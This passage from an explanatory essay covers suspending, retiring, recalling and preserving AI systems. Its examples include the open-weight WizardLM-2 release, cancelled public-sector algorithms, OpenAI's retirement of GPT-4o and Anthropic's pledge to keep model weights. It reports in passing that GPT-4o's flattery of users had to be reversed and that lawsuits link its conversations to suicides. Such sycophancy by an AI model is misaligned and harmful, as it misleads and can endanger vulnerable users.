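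The less obvious danger is that other software may depend on the chatbot. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering system checks with the chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and holds the order if it gets a warning. When the chatbot is off, no warning comes, and a badly written ordering system sends out both medicines. The system should refer the order to a pharmacist if it gets no answer, and the pharmacy can only be sure that it does by switching the chatbot off for an hour on a quiet day. The pharmacy also has to stop the automatic deletion of logs on the day of the suspension, or the evidence will disappear before investigators have decided what to look for. It should also write down in advance what results would justify bringing the chatbot back, because after a month of lost business it will be tempted to accept almost any result.

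Retiring a system permanently requires notice, because customers have to move their records and test a replacement, which can take a hospital months. The usual failure is that the main system is shut down but a copy keeps running unnoticed elsewhere, for example in a branch that installed its own. A list of every service that uses the model, kept up to date from the beginning, prevents this. Few companies keep such a list for software they resell through partners.

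To delete a model properly, a company has to find the backups, the copies on employees' machines and any other models it trained from the original or on its answers. If it never recorded which model came from which, it can't truthfully tell a regulator that the deletion is complete. Deletion is also the only step that nobody can reverse. If the replacement later proves worse, or investigators find they blamed the wrong version, the evidence will be gone.

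### Open-weight copies

None of these steps works on a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copied the weights and put them back online. If 1,000 people download a model on its first day and each independently has only a 1% chance of republishing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000.

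A site that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can still remove the files or attach a warning, and cloud companies can stop offering the model to customers. A host can also use a file's digital fingerprint to block further uploads of it, though changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, which most businesses will do if the new version is at least as good.

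How much it helps to remove an open-weight model from large hosts depends on the harm. If those hosts account for 90% of the model's use and the fault is bad advice about medicines, removal could prevent most of the injuries. If the fault is that the model helps people write malicious software, the criminals are likely to be among those who keep their own copy, and removal would mainly inconvenience other users. The European Commission could request a recall under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, but the developer could not fully comply. The decision to publish the weights therefore matters more than any later attempt to withdraw the model. A developer who is unsure can offer the model only through its own servers for the first six months and monitor it for harm before deciding.

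### Why public bodies have cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled. Their purposes included detecting benefit fraud, predicting crime and assessing risks to children. Common reasons for stopping them were doubts inside the agency about whether the system worked, criticism from campaigners, investigations by journalists and legal action. Many systems were paused or cancelled for several of these reasons together.

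*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It describes six phases, which can repeat. Somebody discovers the harm, diagnoses its cause, publicises it and discusses it with the system's owner. The owner then decides to stop using the system and has to take it out of use.

Neither study can show what percentage of systems ended because someone measured harm, rather than because of cost, protest or a lawsuit. Redden and colleagues count cases where an agency doubted a system's effectiveness, but an ineffective system may waste money without hurting anyone. Johnson and colleagues left out systems that ended only because of cost, since harm is part of their definition. Both also studied only systems that ended, so they can't show whether protest made the difference. Campaigners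 may protest just as often against systems that survive.

Individual cases suggest that measurement often comes late or not at all:

- Michigan used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. It stopped letting the computer decide alone in 2015, after almost two years. When the state later reviewed 22,427 of those decisions, it found that 93% were wrong.
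- Britain's Home Office sorted visa applications with a tool that used nationality as one of its criteria. It agreed to stop in August 2020, days before a court was due to hear a challenge. Nobody had published a figure for how many people the tool had wrongly delayed or refused.
- In the same month, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic had closed the exam halls. About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. The government abandoned them four days after the results came out.

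The exam grades were withdrawn so quickly because hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Teachers tend to be generous, so the comparison did not measure the error, but it did make the harm visible. People accused by MiDAS got their letters one at a time and had no way of knowing about the others. Regularly publishing how many decisions a system makes and how many are overturned on appeal would have helped reveal that harm too.

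### The retirement of GPT-4o

Public bodies mostly cancelled systems that the people affected were glad to lose. With GPT-4o it was the users who objected.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. Many users protested under the slogan "#keep4o", and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o. In September OpenAI partly restricted the model by having ChatGPT pass sensitive or emotional messages to a newer one, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

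The final retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT came on 13 February 2026. OpenAI announced it on 29 January in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT*, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that it had built some of the model's warmth into newer ones. At first, businesses could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

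The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. It is a share of all users, including people with free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users pay, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. If 500 million people use ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% of them is half a million.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 social media posts about the first removal of GPT-4o. Some of the protesters had built their work around the model, and others wrote about it as a companion. Having no choice seemed to turn private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. Evidence from Replika, an AI companion app that removed erotic conversation in February 2023, is similar. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that users reacted as though their companion had become somebody else,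 and some mourned it. Both studies rely heavily on people who chose to post, who are presumably the most upset, so they show that serious distress occurs but not how common it is.

OpenAI still had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. It had had to reverse the model's flattery in April 2025, and several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o's successor gave fewer bad answers to people in distress. The users who stayed with GPT-4o to the end were probably those most attached to it, so the harm from keeping it and from withdrawing it fell largely on the same people.

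Suppose that retiring a chatbot causes a crisis for 600 people, once, and that keeping it causes 50 extra crises a month. Keeping it for a year does as much harm as retiring it, and the company still has to retire it some day and cause the other 600. Delay makes sense only if it reduces the shock by giving people time to find other support or get used to another model. Three months' notice would add 150 crises, so it would lower the total if it cut the 600 to 300, but raise it if it made no difference to the 600.

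OpenAI could have tested which of these was closer to the truth by retiring GPT-4o for randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, offering some of them a longer transition, and comparing how often people in each group showed signs of distress. It reported no such comparison. The test would have affected only people who were going to lose the model anyway, and companies that retire companions in future could have used the result.

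The evidence suggests that two weeks was short notice for people whom OpenAI knew to be attached to GPT-4o, particularly after it had promised plenty of notice. This is a criticism of how OpenAI retired the model and has little bearing on whether it should have. Attachment counts against withdrawal and belongs in *B* with the other drawbacks. If it were enough to rule out withdrawal, nobody could ever remove the chatbots that make people most dependent.

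### Keeping retired models for study

A company can end public access to a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models for research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

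The research argument for keeping copies of withdrawn models is the easiest to defend. With a preserved copy, someone who learns in 2028 that a patient followed a chatbot's advice in 2026 can ask the same version the same question a thousand times and see how often it gives that answer. If OpenAI still has the components of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it is still possible to test which part made the model sycophantic. Courts may also want preserved copies, to check whether an answer recorded in a log was typical of the model.

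A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs around $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running the model is expensive, and investigators need the system prompt, the safety filters, the connected tools and the software that served the answers, as well as the weights. When OpenAI replayed old conversations through new models, differences in that software may have caused some of the largest errors.

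Preserving a model also carries risks. A thief could steal a dangerous model from an archive as well as from a live server, and people whose photographs were used to train a model without their consent have a fair claim to have it destroyed. The Rite Aid order required deletion, so nobody can now measure how much more often the system misidentified Black customers than white ones. In such cases, a regulator could let an independent laboratory finish testing a sealed copy before ordering the company to delete everything.
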